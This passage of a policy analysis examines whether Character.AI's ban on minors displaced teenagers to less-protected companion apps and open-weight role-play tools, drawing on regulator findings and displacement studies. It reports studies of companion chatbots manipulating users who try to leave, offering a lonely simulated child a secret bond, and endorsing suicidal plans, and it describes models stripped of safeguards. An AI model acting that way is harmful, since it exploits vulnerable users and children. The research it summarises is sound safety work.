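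There is less evidence from teenagers themselves. Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues studied teenagers' posts about overreliance on Character.AI, and very few mentioned trying similar sites. But those teenagers could still use Character.AI, so they had less reason to look elsewhere than teenagers did after November 2025.

Replika removed erotic role-play after a ruling by Italy's data protection authority, according to *Me and My Bot* (2026), so there is a precedent for a restriction that began with a regulator. Users posted about their grief on Reddit, but the posts don't show how many of them switched to a rival.

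### How the apps earn money

Talkie, PolyBuzz and Chai are established businesses, unlike the sites that Campo and Colley run. Talkie and Character.AI each have 50 million downloads and a Teen rating on Google Play, according to PPC Land. *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* (Wei, Zhang and Tyson, 2025) reports that PolyBuzz's website had about 19 million visits a month and Character.AI's had more than 100 million.

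*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports that all three mid-sized apps showed advertisements and sold premium add-ons in 2025. Advertising earns a company more the longer a user stays, even if that user is a child with no money. The revenue also helps pay for the company's own marketing. Quentin found Talkie through an advertisement before he used Character.AI, which weakens the argument that closing the best-known service will stop younger children from starting to use companion chatbots.

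One-person sites depend more on subscriptions. Campo allows ten free messages a day and charges $12.49 or $24.99 a month for more. Users can design a character's appearance for free but must pay to create it. If a user stays away for several days, Campo's system sends an email based on their last conversation, along the lines of "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?" Colley gives everyone unlimited messages and charges for longer replies, more personas and several chats with the same character.

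Charging users can make a site safer or more dangerous for a child. A limit of ten free messages stops a 14-year-old without a card far more reliably than an age tickbox does. But a developer who depends on subscriptions has a strong incentive to deepen the user's attachment until they pay. The revenue is also small. Campo's site brought in roughly $100 a month, too little to pay a moderator for a day in most rich countries.

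A mid-sized company can afford to spend more on safety than a smaller one, but it doesn't necessarily do so. It also has more to lose, because it depends on the app stores and regulators can locate it.

### Safeguards at Character.AI, Chai and Nomi

eSafety obtained the most detailed comparison of what companion companies do behind the scenes. In October 2025 it required Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and one other service to answer questions about July to September of that year, just before Character.AI announced its ban. It published its findings in March 2026.

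| | Character.AI | Chai | Nomi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety staff | 37 | 6.5 | None dedicated, out of 7 employees |
| Talk of self-harm | Directed users to help | No referral to help | No referral to help |
| Checks on users' messages | On all models | None on 22% of models | None for self-harm or pornography on half of models |
| Checks on the chatbot's replies | On all relevant models | On all but one, which an outside partner ran | None for pornography on its main model |
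| Users found to be under the minimum age | Permanent ban or suspension | No action | Permanent ban or suspension |

Going by these answers, a teenager who moved from Character.AI to either rival would have had weaker protection, and the most serious gap is in self-harm referrals. Chai told eSafety that it passed messages about self-harm to a separate model that offered "resources and de-escalation", but the regulator still lists Chai among the services that did not direct users to support. eSafety didn't test any of the companies' claims, so its report can't show what a distressed user would have seen.

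The staff numbers are less damning for Chai than they look, because they don't account for how many users each company had. Character.AI had over 20 million monthly users, or about 540,000 per safety worker. If Chai had fewer than about 3.5 million, it had more safety staff per user than Character.AI. Nomi had no dedicated safety staff, which is harder to excuse, although the company said its employees spent some of their time on safety.

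Character.AI confirmed 642 user reports about self-harm in the three months, compared with 28 at Chai and 2 at Nomi. But Character.AI also had far more users, so these counts don't show which service was worst either.

Nomi also had one protection that Character.AI lacked. Its users couldn't share the characters they made, so a child would not come across a stranger's abusive stepfather character while browsing.

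All three companies made changes after the notices. Character.AI ended under-18 chat and introduced age checks in Australia. Chai stopped offering free chat to Australians, began redirecting some harmful prompts and improved its system for user reports. Nomi added a hidden instruction for its companions to refuse child sexual abuse material and never encourage self-harm, and it promised further age checks, according to eSafety's summary.

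Chai's paywall probably keeps out many Australian children, although it doesn't verify anyone's age. It doesn't affect American teenagers who switched to Chai after the ban.

### Chatbots that won't let users leave

Companion apps also differ in how they respond when a user tries to end a chat. De Freitas and colleagues tested six of them with 200 goodbyes each. A language model played the user and exchanged four rounds of messages with a companion before saying goodbye. Two of the researchers checked the replies for manipulation, such as guilt ("You're leaving already?"), a hint at something the user would miss, or a description of the character grabbing the user's arm.

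PolyBuzz's characters replied manipulatively to 59% of goodbyes, compared with 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, an app designed for wellbeing, gave no manipulative replies. With 200 goodbyes per app, the gap between Character.AI and both PolyBuzz and Talkie is too large to be explained by chance. But it could partly reflect which characters the researchers chose, because they picked at random from popular ones on all three apps.

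To find out whether these replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative ones. Those who got the polite farewell sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for another 16 seconds. The most effective manipulation was the companion saying it wanted to tell them one more thing. People who got that reply sent an average of 3.6 more messages and stayed for another 98 seconds.

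The study's summary describes this as up to 14 times more engagement, but it amounts to less than a minute and a half. The time could add up for someone who opens an app ten times a day, but users said goodbye in only about 12% to 23% of the real conversations that the researchers examined first. People stayed out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment, and in a later experiment the same tactics made people more inclined to quit the app. The participants were 42 years old on average and had just started talking to the chatbot. A 14-year-old who has talked to the same character for months might find it much harder to leave.

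PolyBuzz's rate of manipulative goodbyes is about 2.2 times Character.AI's. This ratio doesn't measure the relative risk of an hour on PolyBuzz, because manipulative goodbyes are only one source of harm and perhaps not the main one. Chai, for example, had weaker moderation than Character.AI but half the rate of manipulative goodbyes.

### What the safety tests compare

In most tests, companion apps are much less safe than general-purpose assistants, but few of these tests can show whether one companion is safer than another. Wei and colleagues put 5,000 questions to 16 character platforms. On each platform, they divided the questions among 100 popular characters, then divided the same questions among 100 characters chosen at random. Software judged 65.1% of the answers unsafe on average, compared with 17.7% for ordinary language models.

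Character.AI was one of the 16, so the average doesn't show how it compares with its rivals. The questions were also deliberately difficult, and they covered fraud, defamation and false beliefs as well as sex and self-harm. A character playing a con artist would fail some of them by staying in role. Safety also varied between characters on the same platform, so a teenager's choice of character may matter as well as the choice of app.

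*Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 companion chatbots and 10 assistants with simulated adolescents facing suicidal thoughts, sexual assault or drug use. Two paediatricians rated the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot was involved, and judged 22% of the companions' responses appropriate, compared with 83% of the assistants'. Only 11% of the companions' responses referred the user to a specific source of help.

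*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a study from Singapore, directly compares two companions. It used 960 simulated conversations of 20 turns each with people in a suicidal crisis, including a teenage boy and a teenage girl. A language model marked harmful behaviour, such as endorsing hopeless beliefs or helping with a suicide plan. The table shows how often a conversation contained at least five instances.

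| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful instances |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, as a therapist | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, as a bully | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, as a best friend | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Character.AI did no better than Replika, so a suicidal teenager who moved between them would have gained or lost little. Character.AI's therapist character did worse than its bully character. The teenager would probably have been safer with GPT-5.5, although the judge was also an OpenAI model and may have been biased towards it. Liao and colleagues assembled and annotated their data between May and July 2026, months after Character.AI ended chat for minors, so the results describe what a minor who passes as an adult could encounter there.

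In other assessments, nearly every product fails. Common Sense Media rated Character.AI, Nomi and Replika as unacceptable for minors, and Safe Space Alliance's *Conversational AI Agent Safety Rating (CAASR) Report 2025* (2025) gave its best performer a D+. A parent could reasonably conclude from these ratings that no companion app is fit for a child, but they are of little use for deciding whether moving from one app to another makes things worse.

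KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* comes closer to a child's experience. It used software to simulate children aged 10 to 12 or 13 to 17 in 104 conversations with each of 11 apps, covering 26 kinds of risk. The apps failed in 47% of the conversations. In one failure, Character.AI's chatbot offered a simulated lonely 10-year-old a secret bond that would never end. The conversations were too short to show how an attachment grows over months.

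The evidence supports a narrower claim than critics of the ban usually make. Chai and Nomi reported weaker moderation than Character.AI, and PolyBuzz and Talkie made it harder to say goodbye. Replika handled crises about as badly as Character.AI. These findings don't provide a single figure for how much riskier an hour on a rival app is.

The increase may be larger for minors who had given Character.AI their real age, because they would have moved from its stricter under-18 version to a site that treats everyone as an adult. Liao and colleagues tested Character.AI after that version was no longer available.

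The greatest uncertainty concerns the one-person sites. Researchers usually test popular apps, so they are unlikely to test a site with 400 users. The Bureau found characters built around incest, coercion and self-harm on some platforms, but that doesn't show how often minors chat with them. Running the same simulated conversations on a random sample of these sites would at least show whether they are worse than the larger apps.

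## Role-play tools built on open-weight models

Unlike a companion app, role-play software built on open-weight models may have no operator who could turn minors away, because different parties can supply the character, the chat window and the language model. Geist's warning about chatbots on a teenager's own laptop concerns this kind of software. He is right that an age rule for companies can't reach it, but there is very little evidence that many minors use it.

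### How the parts fit together

The character is a short text that instructs a language model to play a part, like the characters Blake and colleagues describe on Character.AI. The front end provides the chat window and stores the character and the conversation. The model writes the replies and can run on the user's computer, on a rented server, or through a company that charges for the generated text.

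Suppose a 15-year-old asks a pirate captain character where the treasure is. The front end combines the captain's description, the story so far and the new question into one text and sends it to the model. The model continues the text with the captain's answer, and the front end displays it. The model typically doesn't store the exchange, so the front end sends the story again with the next question.

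The captain therefore doesn't depend on any one model. If a model company closes the teenager's account, the teenager can connect a different model and carry on from the same line, though the captain may sound different. Character.AI controlled all three parts and could end minors' chats with one decision. Here, each party controls too little to do that:

- The front end's maker can refuse to serve minors, but they can take their characters to another front end. If users install the software themselves, the maker may never learn who they are.
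- The company hosting the model can refuse an account, but it may know only who pays for it.
- The model's publisher has no further say after the download. People can use and alter open-weight models without the developer's oversight or control, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an international review of AI risks.
- The user chooses the parts and puts them together.

The companion-chatbot laws leave it unclear which of these parties, if any, would be liable.

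### Which checks and filters are possible

| Arrangement | Possible age checks | Possible filters |
|---|---|---|
| A website runs altered open-weight models itself | The website can check every account | The website can screen users' messages and the model's replies |
| Users connect an outside model to a front end | The front end and the model company can each check their own accounts | Both can screen the text that passes through their servers |
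| Everything runs on a home computer | None by a company; a parent can restrict the device | Refusals trained into the model, unless someone has removed them |

A website that runs its own models can restrict minors in all the ways Character.AI did, whether by choice or because it has to. Janitor AI, an adults-only role-play site, introduced age checks for Australia and Brazil in April 2026 and for the UK in June. Users in those countries can take a video selfie, scan an ID or reuse a check they passed on another service. Janitor AI's *Age Verification for Australia, Brazil, and the UK* attributes the checks entirely to those countries' laws and says the site has no plans to extend them. The site uses only IP addresses to decide whom to check. In other countries, it still bans anyone it reasonably suspects of being under 18 but doesn't ask everyone for proof of age.

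When users connect a role-play front end to another company's model, an age check by one company doesn't help the other. The model company might verify that an account belongs to a 45-year-old without knowing that her son uses it through the front end. It receives the story with each request, so it could detect talk of suicide, but it may be unable to tell a distressed child from an adult writing a sad scene.

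On a home computer, only a parent can set limits, and many parents don't know their child has used an AI companion. *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026), the full report of eSafety's survey, found that 43% of parents whose child had used a companion were aware of it, compared with 85% for AI assistants.

A model run at home has some advantages over a companion platform. It doesn't show advertisements or send emails saying it misses the user, and no developer can read the chats. A lonely teenager might be better off without a company trying to prolong the conversation. But nobody screens the replies or notices a crisis, so a suicidal teenager could be in much more danger.

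### Chub AI in Australia

Chub AI is the best-documented example of a website that runs altered open-weight models. It began in March 2023 as a place to share characters and scenarios, and that July it launched its own chat service, with prices starting at $5 a month. The service ran on a free model from Meta, whose release meant that small operators no longer had to train a model to compete with Character.AI. Chub AI's founder told Fortune that the site was soon earning more than $1 million a year, and compared the effect of Meta's release to a gold rush.

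Chub AI was the fourth service in eSafety's 2025 inquiry into companion apps. Every model on Chub AI was "community fine-tuned", meaning outsiders had trained an existing model further and shared the result. Chub AI had trained 56% of them further itself. Community fine-tuned models also made up 15% of Character.AI's models and 17% of Nomi's. Chub AI differed more from those services in how little it did to check what went into its models and what came out.

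It had no dedicated safety staff. It didn't detect messages about self-harm on any of its models, so it couldn't direct a suicidal user to help, and its terms of service didn't prohibit encouraging self-harm. Its only filter on written requests for child sexual abuse material was a list of banned words and phrases, which it applied to 56% of its models. It didn't check the models' replies. Instead, it tried to choose models less likely to produce adult content.

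Chub AI permanently banned users it found to be under its minimum age, and it was the only one of the four services that didn't train its models on users' conversations. These are the company's own answers, but it had little reason to invent a record that was poor overall.

In July 2025, Chub AI blocked explicit characters for everyone in Australia. Australians who searched for some companions then saw a notice that the law restricted content in their country, followed by "Please use a VPN". Using a VPN would probably have bypassed the block.

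On 1 October the company went further and blocked all Australian internet addresses. eSafety links the decision to its dealings with the company, although it didn't send its formal notice until 16 October. The withdrawal shows that a regulator can push a small foreign service out of a country. But because this block also relied on internet addresses, users who had already taken the advice about a VPN could probably have kept using the service.

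In eSafety's survey, 0.4% of children had ever used Chub AI, which would be about 10,000 children nationally. Only about eight children in the sample reported using it, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 4,000 to 20,000 even if the sample were perfectly random, and this one came from volunteer online panels. Herbert and colleagues add that children may have hidden their companion use, especially if they were keeping it from a parent. The children answered in February and March 2026, months after the geo-block, but the figure includes any past use, so it can't show whether the block worked.

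### OpenCharacter and its users' models

Minh Luong told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that some users of his platform, OpenCharacter, brought open-weight models that lacked their original safeguards and would "pretty much say anything". He said most of the chats were romantic or sexual role-play. His impression was that his users were fairly young, but he had no age data and couldn't say whether minors took part in those chats.

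Luong could read the chats, so he could presumably have filtered them too. But the Product Hunt launch page, *OpenCharacter* (2025), promised chat with "no restrictions", and filtering would have removed the main reason to choose the platform.

OpenCharacter launched on 15 February 2025, nine months before Character.AI's ban, so its first users from Character.AI can't have been minors excluded by the ban. They may have wanted looser filters. For people who left Character.AI later, age checks were only one possible reason. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’: Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* describes users furious about advertisements, usage limits, the loss of models they liked and age verification. Several Reddit communities existed to find alternatives or protest the changes.

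A front end that lets users supply the model is also cheap to run, because the users or another company pay much of the computing cost that burdened Character.AI. This helps explain how Luong could run the platform alone.

Luong has since sold OpenCharacter to a buyer he didn't name. The new owner could introduce age checks on the website, but the developer described the software on Product Hunt as open-source and "self-hostable". Anyone who already had a copy could run it without the website.

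### Skill, hardware and money

Running a model at home requires a computer with enough memory. A model with 8 billion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, takes up about 4 gigabytes if each parameter is compressed to half a byte, and many laptops can hold that. At the same compression, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 35 gigabytes, which is too much for most home computers. A teenager who has only a phone is limited to very small models.

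Small models are also getting better, but users with a choice seem to prefer larger ones. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) studied traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of models from different companies. They found that the share of open-weight model traffic going to models with fewer than 15 billion parameters had declined. They caution that people most often run small models themselves, and OpenRouter's data doesn't include that use.

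The best open-weight models are only several months behind the leading closed ones, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). These open models are mostly too big for a laptop, so a teenager who wants to use one usually has to rely on somebody else's servers. That normally means paying, which is an obstacle for a 14-year-old without a card, though companies sometimes offer models for free for a while to attract users, as xAI did on OpenRouter.

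Connecting a front end to a model also takes more patience than installing an app. Writing the character is probably easier, because most of the under-18s in Blake and colleagues' sample had already made one on Character.AI. Cristina López G, a former analyst at the research firm Graphika, told the Bureau that some users form communities to teach one another how to build chatbots without safeguards. A website like Chub AI removes the technical work, and many teenagers could have afforded the $5 a month it charged in 2023.

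The barriers are therefore low for hosted sites and considerably higher for models that teenagers run at home. Someone who chatted for ten minutes a day probably wouldn't bother to set one up, but a 17-year-old who has a gaming computer and a half-finished story and resents filters might well do so, and could move several hours of daily use to it.

### How many minors use these tools

Nobody appears to have counted the minors who use front ends with outside models or run models at home. Herbert and colleagues gave children a list of companion products and let them add others, but fewer than 1% named one that wasn't listed, and they name no tool for running models at home in their results. A report from the Virginia Division of Legislative Services (2026) describes the scientific evidence on minors' use of chatbots in general as limited, and there is almost none on their use of models run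 at home.

Role-play accounted for about 52% of the text that open-weight models handled on OpenRouter in the second half of 2025. Aubakirova and colleagues, who work for OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z, got this figure by having software classify about 0.25% of requests, all from users who had agreed to share data in return for a discount. The role-play category includes games and adult content. Long stories count for more in the figure because the front end resends the earlier text with each new message.

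The share of role-play using open-weight rather than closed models also rose, from about 30% in May 2025 to 58% that autumn. Most of the rise came before Character.AI's ban, so it is weak evidence of displacement from that platform. The data end on 30 November, five days after Character.AI's deadline, and don't include users' ages.

The direct evidence comes from about eight Australian children who had used one hosted site, a developer's impression of his users, and a few teenagers' Reddit posts that name Janitor AI. It shows that some minors use hosted role-play sites with weak safeguards, but provides almost no information about minors who run models at home. Those minors are also unusually hard to find because they don't appear in any company's records and may not think of their software as a "companion" when answering a survey.

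A small number of users could still matter if their risk is high enough. In the earlier invented example, 30% of minors' hours moved to an app 1.5 times as risky as Character.AI, and exposure fell to 0.81 of its old level. If 2 of those 30 percentage points went to open-weight tools instead, exposure would return to its old level only if these tools were 11 times as risky per hour as Character.AI was before the ban. If 10 points went there, 3.4 times would be enough. Eleven seems too high for most teenagers, but 3.4 is plausible for a tool with no safeguards. The result therefore depends heavily on how many hours move, and the heaviest users could make that number large even if few teenagers switch.

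### Where pressure can work

Regulators can act most easily against sites whose operators they can identify. In January 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation into whether Novi Ltd, which runs a companion chatbot service, was complying with age-check rules for pornography (Ofcom, 2026). Janitor AI's age checks suggest that the threat of fines and blocking can change what a site does, at least in countries that make the threat.

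Companies that host models can screen text even when another company runs the app. Chai told eSafety that an outside partner hosted one of its models and checked users' messages. A host could also require front ends to verify users' ages before giving them access to its models, though users who connect their own hosting accounts would need a separate check. A front end could switch hosts if one became strict, so this would work much better if the large hosts acted together.

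App stores can keep out unsafe companion apps, and Australia's code gave them until 9 September 2026 to assess what they must do about adults-only apps. The stores cannot control websites or software that people download directly to a computer.

Payment firms can put pressure on a foreign site that ignores regulators, because most paid sites need to accept cards. Fortune (2025) reports that Civitai, a site for sharing image-generating models, stopped users from making deepfakes of real people after pressure from card processors and a new American law. Use of the site then fell. But cutting a role-play site off from card payments could give more minors access to it, because the site might replace subscriptions with advertising and so remove the paywall that had kept out children without cards.

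Model repositories, the sites where people share models for download, can remove versions without safeguards, but 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found that copies usually outlast the original. Three accounts had made 52% of the compressed copies it counted. Acting against the busiest accounts would therefore make such models harder to find, which might deter a casual user.

Publishers could also make safeguards harder to remove. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* lists this as a research goal and names more careful selection of training data as one approach. *International AI Safety Report 2025* judged the available methods immature. Better methods would help only with future models, because a model that a 16-year-old saved last year will keep working on the same computer whatever the repository or the publisher does now.

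## What happened when other online services were restricted

Researchers have studied how people responded to age checks on pornography sites, Australia's social media ban, China's limits on gaming, and Reddit's action against extreme communities. In most cases, many people kept using the restricted service, while others stopped or moved elsewhere. Total use usually fell where researchers could estimate it, but by much less than use of the restricted service. The most precise studies cover adults, and the studies of children are small or have no comparison group. No study gives a displacement rate that applies directly to minors leaving Character.AI.

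### Age checks for pornography in the United States

Since January 2023, 25 American states have required pornography sites to verify that users are adults. Pornhub, the largest site, checked ages in Louisiana but blocked everyone, including adults, in nearly all the others. XVideos, a Czech rival, stayed open without checking ages. A Pornhub user in Texas could therefore stop, switch to XVideos, or use a VPN to appear to be in another state.

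Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, measured how Google searches changed in response to these laws. They used synthetic control to estimate what would have happened without the laws. In its simplest form, this method combines data from states without such a law into an artificial state whose searches match those of a state with the law until the law takes effect. Any gap after that is the estimated effect. The researchers registered their hypotheses and method in advance, which left them less room to pick a convenient analysis.

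*Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the three months after an age verification law took effect, searches for Pornhub were 51% lower than expected, while searches for XVideos were 48.1% higher and searches for VPNs were 23.6% higher. The researchers also produced 3,200 alternative estimates by varying choices such as the start date and the statistical method. The direction of the change stayed the same in at least 98% of the estimates for each site and in 81% of those for VPNs.

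The estimates imply that total searches for the two sites fell by about 26%. The percentage changes were similar in size, but Pornhub started with about three times as many searches as XVideos. If there were 300 searches for Pornhub and 100 for XVideos before the law, there would be about 147 and 148 afterwards, so the total would fall from 400 to 295.

That probably overstates the fall in viewing. Google assigns a search to a state by its internet address, so a Texan who uses a VPN can disappear from the Texas figures while still watching Pornhub. The two sites also make up only about 40% of the market. Most importantly for minors, search data don't show anyone's age. Pornhub blocked adults too, so adults could account for nearly all of the change.

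*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) avoided some of these problems by using browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 American adults. Comscore, which runs the panel, knows where its members live, so a VPN doesn't hide their browsing. For each state where Pornhub closed, the researchers compared the change in weekly minutes on adult sites with the change over the same weeks in states where it was still open. The table shows what happened to every 100 hours people had spent on the 25 largest adult sites.

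| What happened to the time | Hours | Share of hours on restricted sites |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on sites that never restricted access | 50 | Not applicable |
| Continued on restricted sites, presumably through VPNs | 30 | 60% |
| Moved from restricted to unrestricted sites | 10 | 20% |
| Stopped | 10 | 20% |

The last column is the better comparison for Character.AI because it covers only the services that imposed a restriction. In the exposure formula, it gives s = 0.6, d = 0.2 and q = 0.2. If the hours that stay are no riskier than before, exposure falls as long as the new services are less than twice as risky as the old one. That threshold would stay the same if fewer people got round the restriction, provided the hours that left were still split equally between moving to other services and stopping.

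These results weaken the premise that a restriction excludes people, since most of the affected hours stayed on the restricted site. They also give little support to the fear that users will scatter to obscure sites. Brown and colleagues could track more than 200,000 adult sites and found no meaningful shift to those outside the top 25. Almost all the displaced time went to XVideos and its sister site XNXX. But these were already Pornhub's largest rivals and had ignored the laws, so users had no need to look further.

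The panel misses private browsing, and 87% of its devices are desktop computers, although people mostly watch pornography on phones. The main estimates cover the second month after a closure, so they can't show whether habits changed later.

It also includes no minors, and the indirect evidence about them conflicts. Adults aged 18 to 24 were less likely to stop than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because they used VPNs more. But desktop use fell more in households with children than in those without, which might mean some children had stopped. Brown and colleagues consider the evidence on minors inconclusive.

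People's own accounts suggest more switching to other sites. In a survey by All About Cookies, a privacy website, more than half of the Americans who had been asked to verify their age said they had found a way round it. They most often switched to a less regulated site (45%) or used a VPN (22%), according to Fortune (2026). The browsing records show the opposite, with three times as many hours continuing through VPNs as moving to other sites. Both could be right. The survey counts people rather than hours, so someone who tried another site once would count as having switched, and it isn't limited to pornography.

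### Age checks for pornography in the United Kingdom

In the UK, the duty for pornography sites to check users' ages took full effect on 25 July 2025. By June 2026, all ten of the most popular sites had checks, according to Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026). So did 64 of the top 100, while another ten blocked British users. About 90% of the higher-traffic sites that Ofcom examined had checks, compared with a quarter or fewer of the lower-traffic ones.

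Traffic to sites that introduced age checks fell sharply, while traffic to sites without them stayed broadly stable. Some sites without checks grew, including one that went from nearly 10,000 daily visitors to about 25,000. If these figures are right, most of the lost visits did not reappear on the sites without checks in Ofcom's sample. But the sample covered only 58 of the roughly 20,000 sites with British visitors, and the traffic data miss some VPN use and don't separate children from adults.

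The best evidence on children is Ofcom's *Children’s Passive Online Measurement Pornography services* (2026). Between October 2025 and March 2026, researchers tracked the phones, tablets and computers of 701 British children aged 8 to 14 for 28 days each. Of these children, 8% opened a pornography site at least once. Half of that group reached only sites with age checks, and the other half, 4% of the sample, reached at least one site without them.

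Most visits were too short for much viewing. Almost two thirds lasted less than ten seconds, and many of the children moved quickly from one site to the next, probably looking for one that would let them in. The 26 children who reached unchecked sites spent an average of about 15 minutes on them over the month.

That average leaves out one child in the sample of 701 who accounted for more than half of the group's total time on pornography sites. The child visited seven sites with sexually explicit anime and comics on 23 of the 28 days, and none of the sites checked ages. The study can't show whether the child went there because of age checks elsewhere.

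Ofcom changed its methods between this study and an earlier one, so comparing the two doesn't show how children's behaviour changed in general. But five children visited pornography sites in both studies. Their combined visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to 8 after it introduced age checks, and four of the five visited more sites in the later study. In the earlier study, one 14-year-old boy spent 26 minutes on Pornhub and visited no other pornography site. In the later one, he spent an hour across 25 sites, including 25 minutes on one without an age check.

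His total time more than doubled, but he probably spent much of it being turned away. He spent 25 minutes on the site without checks, about as long as he had previously spent on Pornhub. For him, the checks seem to have changed where he watched pornography rather than how much, which is what critics of restrictions predict. Five children are far too few to show how common this is.

VPN use rose sharply after UK age checks began, according to The Independent's *UK porn site traffic plunges since age checks*, but children may not have been responsible for the rise. In March 2026, 25% of British children aged 11 to 17 told Ofcom they had used a VPN in the past six months, but only 5% had used one to reach content or features meant for older people. PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks across platforms* reports that in other Ofcom research, 5% of children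 said they had bypassed an age check and 16% thought they could.

Children may not admit to getting round a check, so the true figures could be higher. Device tracking can also miss them, because turning on a personal VPN on an iPhone switches off the tracker Ofcom used. Even so, adults who didn't want to show their face or ID probably account for much of the rise.

Age checks did less to keep older teenagers off dating services. In December 2025, about one in ten 15- to 17-year-olds spent time on dating services that had checks, and Ofcom concluded that the checks had made little difference to this age group. Those services have since begun to tighten their checks. Ofcom's finding may be more relevant to Character.AI than the study of 8- to 14-year-olds, because many of the platform's underage users were in their mid-teens and age checks are least reliable for users close to 18.

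The British evidence partly supports the premise that excluded minors move to less protected services, but few seem to have done so. Ofcom's enforcement has also left fewer of these services for them to use. It has investigated the providers of 88 adult services, and 73% of those services have introduced checks or blocked British users.

### Australia's under-16 social media ban

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required platforms such as TikTok, Instagram and YouTube to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. Platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December and over 300,000 more by March, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*.

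Those numbers make the ban look more effective than it was, because an account count can include dormant accounts or several belonging to one child. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), the first official evaluation, compares the answers of the same 803 children aged 10 to 15 before the ban and about three months after it began. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell by only about ten percentage points, and the share who used one at all fell even less.

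| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before the ban | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used Reddit, which is restricted | 6.1% | 9.4% |
| Used Pinterest, which is not | 16.6% | 21.8% |
| Used BeReal, which is not | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Played online games daily | 26.4% | 29.0% |

Only 13% of the children had lost or given up all their accounts on restricted platforms. Most of them, 10% of the whole sample, were still using the platforms without an account of their own. The other 3% had not used any of the platforms in the past four weeks.

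Children rarely needed a clever workaround to keep their accounts. When those who still had an account were asked why, and could give more than one reason, 50.2% said that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 37.1% had an account that listed their age as 16 or over. A platform's check had got the child's age wrong in 18.2% of cases, and only 7.4% mentioned a VPN. The Australian figures therefore mostly show what happens when platforms don't enforce a ban, and are much weaker evidence of where children go when platforms do enforce one.

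The rise in the use of messaging, gaming and some smaller platforms could be early displacement. But the evaluation has no comparison group, and eSafety cautions that the changes might be ordinary fluctuations. Since the frequency of social media use did not fall overall, some children may have added other apps without cutting back on social media.

eSafety also asked about AI chatbots, assistants and companions, and found no significant change in how often children used them. This is the only one of these studies to test whether children who lost access to another service turned to chatbots. It's a weak test, though, because so few of the children stopped using social media. The survey also combined companions with homework tools, so a small rise in companion use could have gone unnoticed.

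Among children who had used social media in the past four weeks, the share whose parents didn't know about it rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. Children who hide their use may find it harder to ask for help when something goes wrong, which would increase the risk even if they stayed on the same platform.

Independent surveys also found that most teenagers were still using the platforms. In March 2026 the Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide prevention charity, surveyed 1,050 Australians aged 12 to 15. More than 60% of those who had accounts before the ban still had access to at least one, according to Fortune (2026). Boing Boing's *Australia's social media ban not working, study finds* reports on a study in the medical journal BMJ that followed 408 adolescents in New South Wales and found that over 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms after three months.

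Compliance may even be falling. A survey by Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues in March and April found that about 27% of 14- and 15-year-olds were complying, according to the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago. By June the overall rate was down to 6%, according to Max Planck Society's *Social media*. Only 423 of the 792 teenagers in the June survey had also taken part in April, so a change in who answered could explain part of the drop. *Why Bans Fail* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) argues that a ban that is easy to get round may depend on reaching a tipping point, where enough teenagers have left that others find it worthwhile to follow.

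Most of the teenagers who stayed gave social reasons, according to ECONtribute's *Why Bans Fail* (2026), a policy brief on the same research. Their friends were still there, and they worried about missing out. Those who complied said they found it harder to keep up with friends and felt more bored.

### China's limits on gaming

In 2019 China limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, found no sign that heavy play fell in the segment of the industry they studied. In 2021 China tightened the limit to one hour a day, only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. The finding may not apply to the 2021 rule.

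The study is evidence that a national limit on playing time can fail to reduce heavy use, even where the government has far more control over companies than in the United States. It counts against the premise that restrictions reduce minors' use of the restricted service, but only if minors did much of the heavy playing. If adults did most of it, minors could have cut down without changing the total much. The result also covers only one segment, so it can't show whether players spent more or less time on other games.

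California's two-hour daily limit for children on companion chatbots will face the same problem of identifying who is a minor.

### Reddit communities that moved to their own sites

Reddit's sanctions against two communities provide better evidence on what happens to people who move. r/The_Donald was a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels was for men who resented their lack of sexual partners. When Reddit sanctioned them, each set up its own website and urged members to follow. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020) compares the communities before and after the move.

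Both communities became less active, with fewer posts, active users and newcomers. But the language on The_Donald's new site showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation. Individual members may not have changed, since the average could also have become more extreme because milder members stayed behind. Either way, someone who joined the new site would have encountered a harsher group.

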